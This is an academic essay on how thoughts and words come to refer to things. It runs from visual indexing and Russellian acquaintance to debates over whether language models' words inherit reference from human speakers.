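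Raftopoulos and Müller argue that a visual system can join neighbouring elements, interpret shapes as varying smoothly and treat bodies as rigid without having the concept of an object. They call these rules operational constraints. The system follows them because of how it is built, and the perceiver neither believes them nor uses them as premises. John Haugeland had argued that seeing objects as objects requires standards for what counts as a thing, and that other animals don't apply such standards. Raftopoulos and Müller reply that the constraints already serve the function of Haugeland's standards, and that animals probably have these constraints too.

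This seems right for the simplest cases, since a rule for joining edges does nothing else. Experiments with infants are harder to interpret. In those Pylyshyn discusses, eight-month-olds kept track of things that went behind a screen, but not if they had first seen the things taken apart and put back together, or poured from a beaker. Since the things could look identical in both conditions, the infants may have been using knowledge of what the things were. Pylyshyn accepts this possibility but suggests that early vision might be responding to what the infants had just seen, as it does when it responds differently to an item that slides out of view and one that shrinks away. The evidence he cites is compatible with either explanation.

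Pylyshyn also concedes to defenders of sortal concepts that singling out a table or a person in the full sense requires such a concept, and he describes what an index selects as "something less than full-blooded individual objects". But he argues that concepts aren't enough, because one must already have a way to select a thing to judge whether it fits a description. Defenders of sortals could accept this and still deny that an index refers to a table. On their view, the index gives the mind access to something that the concept of a table later turns into an object of thought.

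### From "that" to kinds, absent things and numbers

Pylyshyn says that an index lapses once its object is no longer in view, but most of what people think about is out of sight. An example from the philosopher Brian Loar, which Raftopoulos and Müller use, illustrates the difficulty. Jones sees the same man on the train every morning. One evening the man appears on television, and Jones doesn't recognise him. Jones now has two files for one man. He would have only one if he had been able to follow the man from the train to the studio. Since he couldn't, he has to recognise the man's face or learn some fact that connects the two files, and an index can't provide either.

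Raftopoulos and Müller answer that a file begins a longer causal chain. They compare it to Kripke's example of someone who points to a star and names it "Alpha Centauri". The name still refers to the star when people use it in the daytime, because their use goes back to that act of pointing. On this account, the initial contact needs no description, but a name or a memory has to preserve the reference afterwards.

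For kinds, Raftopoulos and Müller draw on Hilary Putnam's account of the word "water". A speaker points to a sample and uses the word for anything that behaves as pure samples of that liquid do. What else counts as water then depends on the world. An object file could supply the sample, but the qua problem returns because the sample is also a liquid and a drink. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover words for natural kinds.

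Indexes may help to explain how people recognise small numbers. We can tell almost at once that there are three dots on a page, but larger groups take longer. According to Pylyshyn, this is because each dot attracts an index and the mind only has to count the indexes in use. He and Lana Trick found that people could do this with a few squares placed side by side but not with squares nested inside one another, which early vision doesn't separate. But counting the indexes takes a further ability, which the indexes themselves don't supply. The explanation also works only up to four or five, and it doesn't cover how anyone can think about the number seventeen, which has no location and reflects no light. Raftopoulos and Müller don't try to explain such thoughts, and they call their proposal only the first step towards grounding concepts in general.

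## The view that understanding requires acquaintance

Even if a system can refer to a dog by locking on to it, it may not understand anything about dogs. Many philosophers have thought that understanding requires acquaintance, a direct awareness of the things one thinks about. Someone who has read everything about pineapples but never tasted one doesn't fully understand what people mean by the taste of pineapple. A model that learns only from text might be in the same position with everything it has read about.

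How serious this problem is depends on what counts as acquaintance. On the original version of the view, nobody is acquainted even with a table, but on some later versions a thinker who has only heard a thing's name can meet the requirement.

### Russell's principle

Bertrand Russell, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. We are acquainted with whatever we are directly aware of, without relying on inference or any knowledge of truths. We know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing has a certain property. Before an election, for example, a voter knows that some candidate will get the most votes. The voter may have met that candidate, but doesn't know which one it is.

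Russell then argued as follows, using "proposition" for what someone believes or supposes:

1. To judge or suppose something, we must know what we are judging or supposing.
2. So we must attach some meaning to the words we use.
3. The meaning we attach to them must be something with which we are acquainted.
4. So we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything that makes it up.

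Russell says little in support of step 3. The step is plausible for words such as "pain", but a person might understand "and" simply by being able to reason with it.

Russell thought we are acquainted with only a few kinds of things. They are sense-data, such as the colour and hardness that a table presents to us, things we remember, our own thoughts and feelings, probably ourselves, and universals, which are general ideas such as whiteness and brotherhood. In his view, we are not acquainted with tables or other people. We know a table only as the physical object that causes certain sense-data, and Bismarck only under some description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

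Even this description depends on acquaintance, because "German" must lead back to something the thinker has experienced, such as travelling in Germany or seeing it on a map. As with Harnad's dictionary, we can't explain every word using only other words, and Russell thought the explanations must end in things we know without a description.

In 1903, Russell thought we were acquainted with more things than he later allowed. Geirsson points out in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts* that Russell then said he was acquainted with a man called Smith and knew Smith's wife by description. Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, describes the kind of case that led to Russell's later, stricter list. A tourist believes that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high, then looks at a mountain and believes it is lower than that, without realising it is Mont Blanc. If each belief simply contained the mountain,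 the tourist would believe a contradiction, but the tourist is not irrational. Russell concluded that we are acquainted only with things about which nobody could make such a mistake.

Recanati thinks this was unnecessary, because a person can be directly aware of the same mountain in two different ways. Later defenders of acquaintance have mostly agreed, allowing that people are acquainted with mountains, dogs and one another.

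### Looser versions of the requirement

Recent debate is about singular thought, which is thought directly about a particular thing rather than about whatever fits a description. Bell (2023) argues in *Singular Thought* that philosophers use the term for several distinct notions. Some who think singular thought requires acquaintance require only causal contact with the thing, while others also require some kind of knowledge.

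In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans held that thinkers must know which thing they are thinking about. He allowed three ways of knowing this: perceiving the thing now, being able to recognise it, or knowing a fact that is true of it alone. Suppose someone once saw two identical steel balls circling the same point, and now remembers nothing about one that isn't also true of the other. Evans held that this person can't think about just one of them. For thoughts based on perception, he also required that thinkers be able to work out where the thing is in relation to themselves. Applied to an AI system, his test is whether the system can distinguish the thing it is thinking about from everything else.

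In *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), John Campbell argued that we know what "that" refers to by consciously attending to the thing. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects in a region where they report seeing nothing. On Campbell's view, such a person may point correctly and still not know what "that" refers to. By the same reasoning, an AI system would know what "that" refers to only if it were consciously attending to the object.

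Geirsson also requires conscious attention, and gives the example of a driver who arrives safely but can't remember any of the obstacles on the way. Geirsson concludes that the driver perceived the obstacles without having thoughts about any of them in particular. This is weaker evidence than blindsight, since the driver may have had such thoughts and forgotten them.

Recanati, whose version doesn't mention consciousness, holds that we think about a thing using a mental file, which collects information we get through some relation to the thing, such as seeing or holding it. The file is about whatever the information comes from, even if much of the information is wrong. Some files last only as long as we can see the thing, while others, such as a file on Mont Blanc, take in information from any source. The test is whether the system has a file with an information link to the object. Recanati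 treats having this link as a norm for files, so someone can open a file before the link exists. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have done this for Neptune when he had only inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

Imogen Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015) connects reference with justification. Suppose someone looks at an orange on a table and forms beliefs about its colour and shape. On Dickie's account, these beliefs are about that orange because attending to it is a good way of getting its properties right. A justified belief formed this way would be false of the orange only through bad luck, and its being true of the orange would not be mere luck. An AI system meets this condition if its way of forming beliefs is tied to one object in the same way.

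### Dropping the requirement

Robin Jeshion replaces acquaintance with significance, holding that people open a mental file on an individual only if the individual matters to their plans, feelings or motives. On this account, a hiker who finds fresh bear droppings and thinks "he is close to us" is thinking about that bear without having seen it. Geirsson replies that the hiker is thinking only about whichever bear left the droppings. Geirsson also argues that caring about whoever assembled our hamburger would not be enough to give us a singular thought about that person, even though we are causally connected to them.

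Evans would have agreed with Geirsson. He introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip, and argued that believing something about Julius is just believing it about the inventor of the zip, since nobody gains a new belief by making up a name. David Kaplan disagreed and held that names can extend what we can think about.

John Hawthorne and David Manley reject every acquaintance requirement. They ask why Le Verrier couldn't think about Neptune through its effects on Uranus if we can think about Homer through his poems and about Jack the Ripper through his crimes. They also argue from the way we report beliefs. If it is true to say "John believes that Ann can learn tennis", then John has a singular thought about Ann.

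Recanati accepts that acquaintance comes in degrees, but he has a good objection to the argument from reports. Suppose John has never heard of Ann, who is six, but believes that every six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons. Someone might tell Ann, "John believes that you can learn tennis in ten lessons", which would be true in one sense. By the argument from reports, John would then have a singular thought about a child he has never heard of. Recanati reports that Hawthorne accepted this consequence at a seminar in 2008. For anyone who finds it implausible, the example suggests that belief reports are a poor guide to what a person is thinking about.

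### Three systems

The table applies these tests to a model trained only on text, a model also trained on images, and an agent whose camera follows an object. It assumes that these systems can have thoughts and beliefs, which many philosophers deny.

| Requirement | Text only | Text and images | Camera agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: direct awareness | Only if conscious | Only if conscious | Only if conscious, and then only of sense-data |
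| Evans: knowing which thing | By description | By description or recognition | Also by perception, if it can locate the object |
| Campbell: conscious attention | No, since it perceives no objects | Only if conscious | Only if conscious |
| Recanati: a file with an information link | Perhaps, through names | Perhaps, through names and pictures | Yes, if it keeps a file on the object |
| Dickie: justification tied to one object | Perhaps, through reliable text | Perhaps, through reliable text and pictures | Yes, while tracking is reliable |
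| Jeshion: significance | Only if things matter to it | Only if things matter to it | Perhaps, since its task depends on the object |
| Hawthorne and Manley: no acquaintance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, applies Russell's distinction between knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description to text-only models. Schüle thinks they lack knowledge by acquaintance because they have no perception, so they don't know what "this chair" means. Schüle thinks they also lack knowledge by description, because that would involve analysing the logical form of sentences and comparing them with the facts.

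The argument about "this chair" is convincing when the phrase refers to a chair that someone can see. A person who hears "this chair is broken" over the telephone understands the words but, like the model, lacks the speaker's knowledge of which chair it is. But Russell's strict version can't explain what the model lacks and the speaker has, because on that version nobody is acquainted with chairs. The argument needs a looser version, and some looser versions are easier for a model to satisfy.

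A text-only model might satisfy Evans's requirement by description, since its training text contains many facts that are true only of Bismarck. But the words in those descriptions also have to refer to something. Recanati's version may avoid this problem because, as Geirsson interprets it, a person can be acquainted with someone by receiving a name that other speakers have passed down. If a model can receive names in this way, it has an information link to Bismarck, though not to the chair in the caller's room.

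Training on images gives a model another link to the world. Schüle objects that a model with images or sensor data would still have only mediated access to the world. But people see the world through their eyes and a great deal of processing in the brain, so mediation alone can't rule out acquaintance on the looser versions. Geirsson allows that someone who has seen Barack Obama only on television can have singular thoughts about him. A model that recognises Obama in a new photograph might therefore meet Evans's requirement, but it wouldn't meet Geirsson's unless it could also pay conscious attention.

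The camera agent comes closest to the ordinary case of seeing something and thinking "that". When a drone follows a red car through traffic, the car affects what the camera records, and the drone can locate the car well enough to stay behind it. If the car goes under a bridge and the drone comes out following an identical one, the drone's file will mix information from both. It may then be unclear which car the file is about, and on Dickie's account anything the drone still gets right about the first car may be right only by luck.

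A system could track an object perfectly and still fail Campbell's test. A drone without consciousness would resemble a person with blindsight, who can point to an object without knowing what "that" refers to. A tracking experiment couldn't detect this failure, because it measures only whether the system keeps following its object.

### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives the strongest case against the view that thought requires perception. He opposes the argument that language models have no genuine thoughts because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images.

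The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his vision covered and his limbs held apart so that they could not feel one another. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he is able to see and feel even though he isn't doing so. Chalmers therefore turns to an AI system that starts by thinking only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His argument has three steps:

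1. We can conceive of such a system.
2. What we can conceive of is possible, unless there is some special reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the reasons on offer is good enough.

Most of the discussion concerns step 3. One possible reason to accept it is that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience. Another is that every thought depends on relations to the environment, and others appeal to the body, action or tool use. Chalmers replies to each that the evidence supports a claim about some thoughts, not all. The concept of red may depend on seeing colours, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. Even if all human concepts had a sensory basis, other kinds of thinker might have concepts without one.

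A critic could dispute step 1 by asking, as Harnad would, what makes the system's symbol for two mean two. Merely imagining that the system thinks about numbers doesn't answer this question. Chalmers suggests that such concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's psychology, so his case is stronger if relations among internal states can be enough for meaning.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red" or "painful", or think "this" or "that" about things it perceives. It could think of Obama or water only by description. But it could still think that something causes its thoughts, or speculate about quantities related by laws.

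Language would remove some of these limits. If the thinker could also receive and produce text, Chalmers argues, it could come to think about Obama much as we think about someone we read about in a newspaper, because the word "Obama" connects its thoughts to the man. If someone told it "that person is hungry", it could reply using "that person" to refer to whoever the speaker meant. It still couldn't fully master "red". Chalmers concludes only that language models could lack senses beyond text and still be able to think, not that they do think.

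The argument works well against the view that understanding requires sensing, but Russell's principle doesn't require sensing. Russell thought we are acquainted with universals and with our own thoughts, and he could have accepted that a being might be acquainted only with these. Chalmers also supposes that his pure thinkers are conscious. A defender of Russell could therefore agree that they are possible and still deny that a system without any awareness could understand arithmetic.

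Chalmers is less sure what images add. Suppose someone converts an image file into text and gives it to a powerful text-only model. The model may process this text much as an image-trained model processes the file, so it is hard to see why only one of them should have sensory concepts. Perhaps neither does, or perhaps text and images play different roles in the two systems. Chalmers leans towards saying that the text-only model also has a kind of sensing.

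### Whether acquaintance needs concepts

Proops (2014), in *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited*, points out that Russell contrasted acquaintance with knowledge by description and, separately, with knowledge of truths. The second contrast matters more for the question about concepts. Russell held that someone who sees a shade of brown knows the colour itself completely, and that learning that it is brown or rather dark adds only truths about it. On his view, acquaintance is therefore "logically independent of knowledge of truths", although he thought it rash to assume that people are ever acquainted with something without knowing some truths about it.

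Sellars's attack on the Given concerns justification, so it leaves open whether acquaintance involves concepts. The qua problem is more troublesome, because a person who sees a brown patch is aware of its shape and size as well as its colour. Russell could say that the person is acquainted with all three at once and needs to select one only to think about it. But then understanding "this colour" takes more than acquaintance, and selecting the colour might require a concept.

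In *Knowledge By Acquaintance*, Markunas treats acquaintance as an ability to single out one object from others of its kind, and argues that it need not involve knowing any truth. This covers cases that visual indexes don't, since Markunas thinks we can be acquainted with the natural numbers. The phrase "of its kind" may not bring back sortal concepts, because a creature might be able to tell things of a certain kind apart without having a concept of the kind, as infants may do with the objects they keep track of.

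The looser versions of the view differ on whether acquaintance requires concepts. An information link of Recanati's sort can exist without any. Evans's requirement involves concepts because he applied his generality constraint to every thought about an object. Campbell thought that conscious attention to objects can't depend on our concepts of them, because it explains how we come to have those concepts. Raftopoulos and Müller dispute this.

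### What a system without acquaintance would lose

Lack of acquaintance with a name's bearer seems to affect understanding more than reference. Geirsson retells a case from Evans in which a man joins a conversation about Louis XIII and begins to use the name "Louis" correctly. Through a series of confusions, he leaves believing that Louis is a basketball player. Geirsson holds that the man can still use the name to refer to the king but has no singular thoughts about him. The man has a general understanding of the name, enough to use it in conversation, but lacks the specific understanding that comes from knowing who its bearer is.

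Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes a similar distinction for language models. People refer to Napoleon, electrons and black holes without having perceived them, so a lack of direct perception can't by itself show that a model's words don't refer. Rhee also notes that we judge whether other people are referring to something by how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections, since we can't inspect their private images and memories. Rhee thinks language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which comes from human language and doesn't amount to human understanding.

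This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference always requires direct contact. But the tests we use to decide whether a person is referring to something may be reliable only because people usually have the perceptions and memories that go with their words. A model could pass the same tests without any such perceptions or memories, and we would then need a separate reason to trust the tests.

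Sensory words probably resemble names in this respect. A thinker who has never seen colours can use "red" to refer to red by relying on other speakers, but would only partly understand the word. The loss is greater for "this" and "that". If a text-only model produces the words "this chair" and nobody has mentioned a chair, the words fail to refer, because there is no chair in view and no earlier use of a name can supply a referent.

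Names may also depend on acquaintance when they are first introduced. Peter Geach held that somebody must be acquainted with a thing before anyone can use a word as its name, though later speakers need not be. Neptune seems to be a counterexample, since Le Verrier had only inferred that the planet existed. But he inferred it from observations of its effects on Uranus, and those who count observing a thing's effects as a weak form of acquaintance can say that the name did begin with acquaintance.

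## The view that reference is inherited from human speakers

Someone who has never been to Paris can still refer to it, because other people already use the name for the city. On this view, a language model's words refer in the same way, because they descend from human uses of the same words. The model therefore needs no camera, no description that singles out the city, and perhaps no understanding of what it produces. The view is mainly about the words in a model's output, and extending it to the vectors inside the model requires a further argument.

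### The octopus

Much of the recent debate starts from an argument that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. Eventually it can imitate perfectly how they use the word "coconut". But the octopus has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means. They think a language model that learns only from text is in the same position. In outline:

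1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, meaning the signs and the order they come in.
2. What a message means depends on how its form relates to things outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal that relation.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, however many it overhears.

Step 3 is open to dispute, since patterns in text may carry more information about the world than one would expect. But the inheritance view can accept the whole argument. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the conclusion is about what a system can learn, which is a separate question from whether its words refer. The octopus might know nothing about coconuts and still produce a word that refers to them.

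### How Luke refers to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, adapted from Hilary Putnam, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends it as a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result.

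Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. On an older theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Luke's description fits Gödel, so on that theory his message would be about Gödel and would be true. Another description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", need not fit Peano either. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Peano's contemporaries actually called him Georg Kreisel and that he became "Peano" only later. Luke would still be referring to him.

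In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes the reference of a name, either by pointing to its bearer or by giving a description, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. Kripke added that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

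Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of things, such as "water". On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been using it for. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when they use it. It does so because they defer to experts who know the difference.

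### What training is supposed to supply

Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's ignorance of Peano does not prevent it from referring to him, since Luke is almost as ignorant and still does. People have used the words in its training text to refer to things, and that history exists whether or not the model has access to it. On their account, training puts the model in contact with names that already refer, as reading the article did for Luke.

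Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the way Luke does. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", models should do well, because they learn relations between words best. It is harder to establish whether models intend to use words as the community does. This intention must be simple enough for young children to have, since they use names without consciously thinking about reference. Ants plainly lack even that, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know whether language models have it.

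Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to supply the link that Mandelkern and Linzen left open, while assuming that models have no mental states at all. Koch argues that Kripke's intention is needed only when a speaker first borrows a name. People mostly use names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that they don't intend to use the name differently. When a name is first borrowed, however, something has to ensure that the borrower's uses will continue the earlier ones. The intention does this for people, and Koch argues that a language model's design can do it instead during pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token of human text. Developers build the model to apply words as those texts do, so it has no opportunity to use "Napoleon" differently.

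A chatbot will call an aardvark Napoleon if its user has a pet aardvark with that name. Koch can treat this use of the name as a second chain, which begins with the user and lasts only as long as the chat. Koch also extends the argument from names to any word, such as "gold", "tiger" or even "money", that applies to whatever is of the same type as certain samples.

A second version of Koch's argument comes closer to covering internal states. Gareth Evans noticed that a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's version of this information could be its stored data about which words tend to surround the name. For the name "Barack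 Obama", those data come from texts by people who got their information from Obama, either directly or through others.

Names with many bearers are a problem for this version. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, consider a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. On this version, if most of the training data about the name came from a famous boxer, the message would refer to the boxer. The message more plausibly refers to the customer, as Kripke's chain would imply, since the customer's name was presumably in the model's input.

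### Words that have no first naming

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on the speaker's mind. They grant that the argument may work for names like "Peano", but object that the history of "democracy" or "love" seems to lead back to people's concepts, not to an object that somebody once pointed at. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" need a speaker with a location and intentions, and it is unclear where a language model is when it produces "here".

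The words in the second group are an exception. Like "this chair", they depend on the speaker's situation, which no earlier use can supply. "Democracy" is less of a problem for the comparison with people. If the word has no anchor in the world, people's uses of it have none either, so the example counts against causal theories in general rather than against applying them to language models.

Baggio and Murphy do reject those theories in general. In their view, it is people, not words, that refer, and models lack the mental structures that let people do so. But they also want to say that a model's biography of Peano is partly true and partly false, so they suggest that a model's text can be about Peano or electrons even though the model doesn't refer to them. It is hard to see how this differs from what Mandelkern and Linzen want. "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because of where Peano taught,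 so the name must somehow pick him out.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that models' words have their usual meanings but thinks the causal theory covers too few of them, because it explains little about words like "all" and "might", which don't stand for things. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words as words of a certain language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", aware only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that settles into the shape of those words means nothing, because grammar played no part in how it got there. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their standard meanings.

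This widens the view's scope, but the view still depends on history. "Mbwa" refers to dogs because Swahili speakers use it for dogs and the person repeating it got it from them, not because of a sensitivity to nouns and verbs.

### Whether training passes names on

Koch's argument depends on the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Green doubts this, because models represent words as vectors based on statistics, which is probably not how people learn them. Green also doubts that models can use words, as people do, to describe a beach ball in front of them or to apologise. These differences are real, but the only similarity Koch needs is that a name keeps its referent. Two people can learn "Peano" in different ways, use it for different purposes and still refer to the same man.

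Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, makes a more serious objection. Kripke's chain consists of people communicating with each other, but in training, Wheeler argues, texts serve only as data about which words are likely to follow which. Someone could use a shelf of philosophy books to find out how often philosophers write "and". It would make no difference to the count that Kant was expressing thoughts. (Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence, but the description of training as prediction is correct.)

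A causal route still runs from Obama to people's writing about him, and from their writing to a model's use of his name. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that this kind of route can preserve reference even when nobody is communicating with the model. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare.

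Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentence. If a program instead drew single words at random, each word would keep its reference, but any sentence they happened to form would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models resemble the first program. The models preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on.

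Wheeler agrees that the outputs have meaning only because people wrote the training text, so an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that came together by chance would not produce truths. But Wheeler thinks the designers' intentions connect the outputs to the world. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, yet it displays a truth because somebody designed it to. Lederman and Mahowald object to a similar idea. They point out that two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. This is a good reason to prefer an account based on the text's history.

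### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing a language model produces has a literal meaning. Their premises are that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to be talking about baseball equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. Her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners found another interpretation more natural. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses,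 and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that even an unambiguous word needs a speaker who connects it to the conventions of a particular language, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

The intentions they require needn't be conscious. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and it is enough that a thought containing one of these concepts led her to speak. To support the second premise, they argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it learns only to predict tokens and gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

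The point about vectors holds for older systems such as Word2vec. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Word2vec gave "bank" a single vector whether the text was about rivers or money. In current models, the point holds only for the first step, before attention takes the surrounding words into account. A model can therefore be in different states when it writes about the two kinds of bat, and the difference can affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that vectors, like marks, are open to countless interpretations, so a difference between two vectors doesn't make either one about animals. But on the inheritance view, the vectors don't have to determine what the word refers to on their own, because the word's history has already narrowed its meaning to a few possibilities and the model's state only has to select one.

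They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If this community's text had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would learn the same weights as a model trained on English. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. This is a fair objection to how Lederman and Mahowald state their view, but it doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. Putnam's two communities had the same beliefs about water and still referred to different liquids. Someone who accepts this can say that the two models, though internally identical, produce words with different meanings.

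The two sides are more evenly matched in the dispute over Kripke's condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the aardvark passage as evidence that even deferring to other speakers requires an intention, and Kripke's wording supports them. Koch replies that Kripke introduced the condition to exclude people who change a name's use, and that a model's design can also prevent such changes. If the condition exists only to ensure continuity of use, it is reasonable to let something other than an intention meet it.

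Grindrod thinks much of this debate applies theories of how mental states come to be about things, when it should apply theories of how words do. Grindrod accepts that a model trained only to predict text probably fails the leading tests for mental states, but argues that this doesn't make the model's words meaningless, because using a word meaningfully depends on a language that already exists.

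The view that reference is inherited from human speakers seems right for the standing meanings of words. "Bat" has two such meanings in English, whoever or whatever produces the word. When context doesn't determine which one applies, intentions may still be needed to do so, and in such cases there may be no fact about what a model's sentence means. Green accepts this and notes that people's sentences are sometimes ambiguous in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that users only pretend that a model's words mean something, as they might with a trail left by ants. The comparison fails because the ants' trail, unlike the model's words, doesn't derive from anyone's use of language.

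### A name with no history

Lederman and Mahowald also found a case that inheritance doesn't easily explain. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them using only that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so ChatGPT had no earlier reference to inherit.

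In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be capable of this, given earlier results with pictures generated by code. Here even the things that the names refer to are new. They consider four ways in which human intentions might still supply the reference:

- Human feedback during later training might connect the model's words to the world, but models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
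- The developers might have intended all the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to refer to a temperature. This faces the objection about the two teams.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, the model's answer would seem to refer just as well.
- Readers might give the name its reference by interpreting it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising idea, but it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only on nights before rain, people could use it to predict the next day's weather, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

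The difficulty disappears if models have intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, which the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The theory requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald take the new names as some evidence that language models have such states. If models do have them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is also doubtful.

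Inheritance can explain part of the first example. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" have histories of their own, and the description connects to the world through them. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, much as Evans introduced "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. But inheritance doesn't explain what makes "Marion Starlight" a name for whoever fits the description. The description may also fail to single out Robespierre, since Louis Antoine de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, that may be because of what happened inside the model when it chose a person to describe.

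One could also deny that the new names refer while accepting that the old ones do. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, and it fits a position that Grindrod draws from Evans, on which models can use existing names but can't establish new ones. Someone who holds this view must say that a text isn't about anyone even if it reads as a description of Robespierre and someone could guess his identity from it.

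### Other people's concepts

If the inheritance view is correct, a language model can produce words that refer to dogs without having the concept of a dog, but only because people have already established what those words refer to. Whoever first used a word for dogs faced the qua problem, and the view doesn't explain how they solved it. They may have needed a concept, or perception may have been enough. In either case, the model's words inherit the reference that earlier speakers established.

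Floridi, Jia and Tohmé mean this kind of inheritance when they say that language models circumvent the grounding problem. Inheritance violates the zero semantic commitment condition, since all the meaning comes from outside the system. Harnad would call such meaning parasitic. Grindrod notes that Harnad argued in a 2024 dialogue with GPT-4 that language models still have the grounding problem.

Both claims are compatible with the view that the words refer. Luke also circumvents the problem in Peano's case, and his message is still about Peano. But Luke learned many other words by encountering the things they stand for, whereas a text-only model borrows every word it has. Mandelkern and Linzen offer a case closer to the model's. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy writes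 that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would probably say that he is referring to Peano. This suggests that a speaker can borrow every word for the outside world and still refer to things in it. But our confidence that Izzy refers may depend on his being a human with thoughts and experiences.

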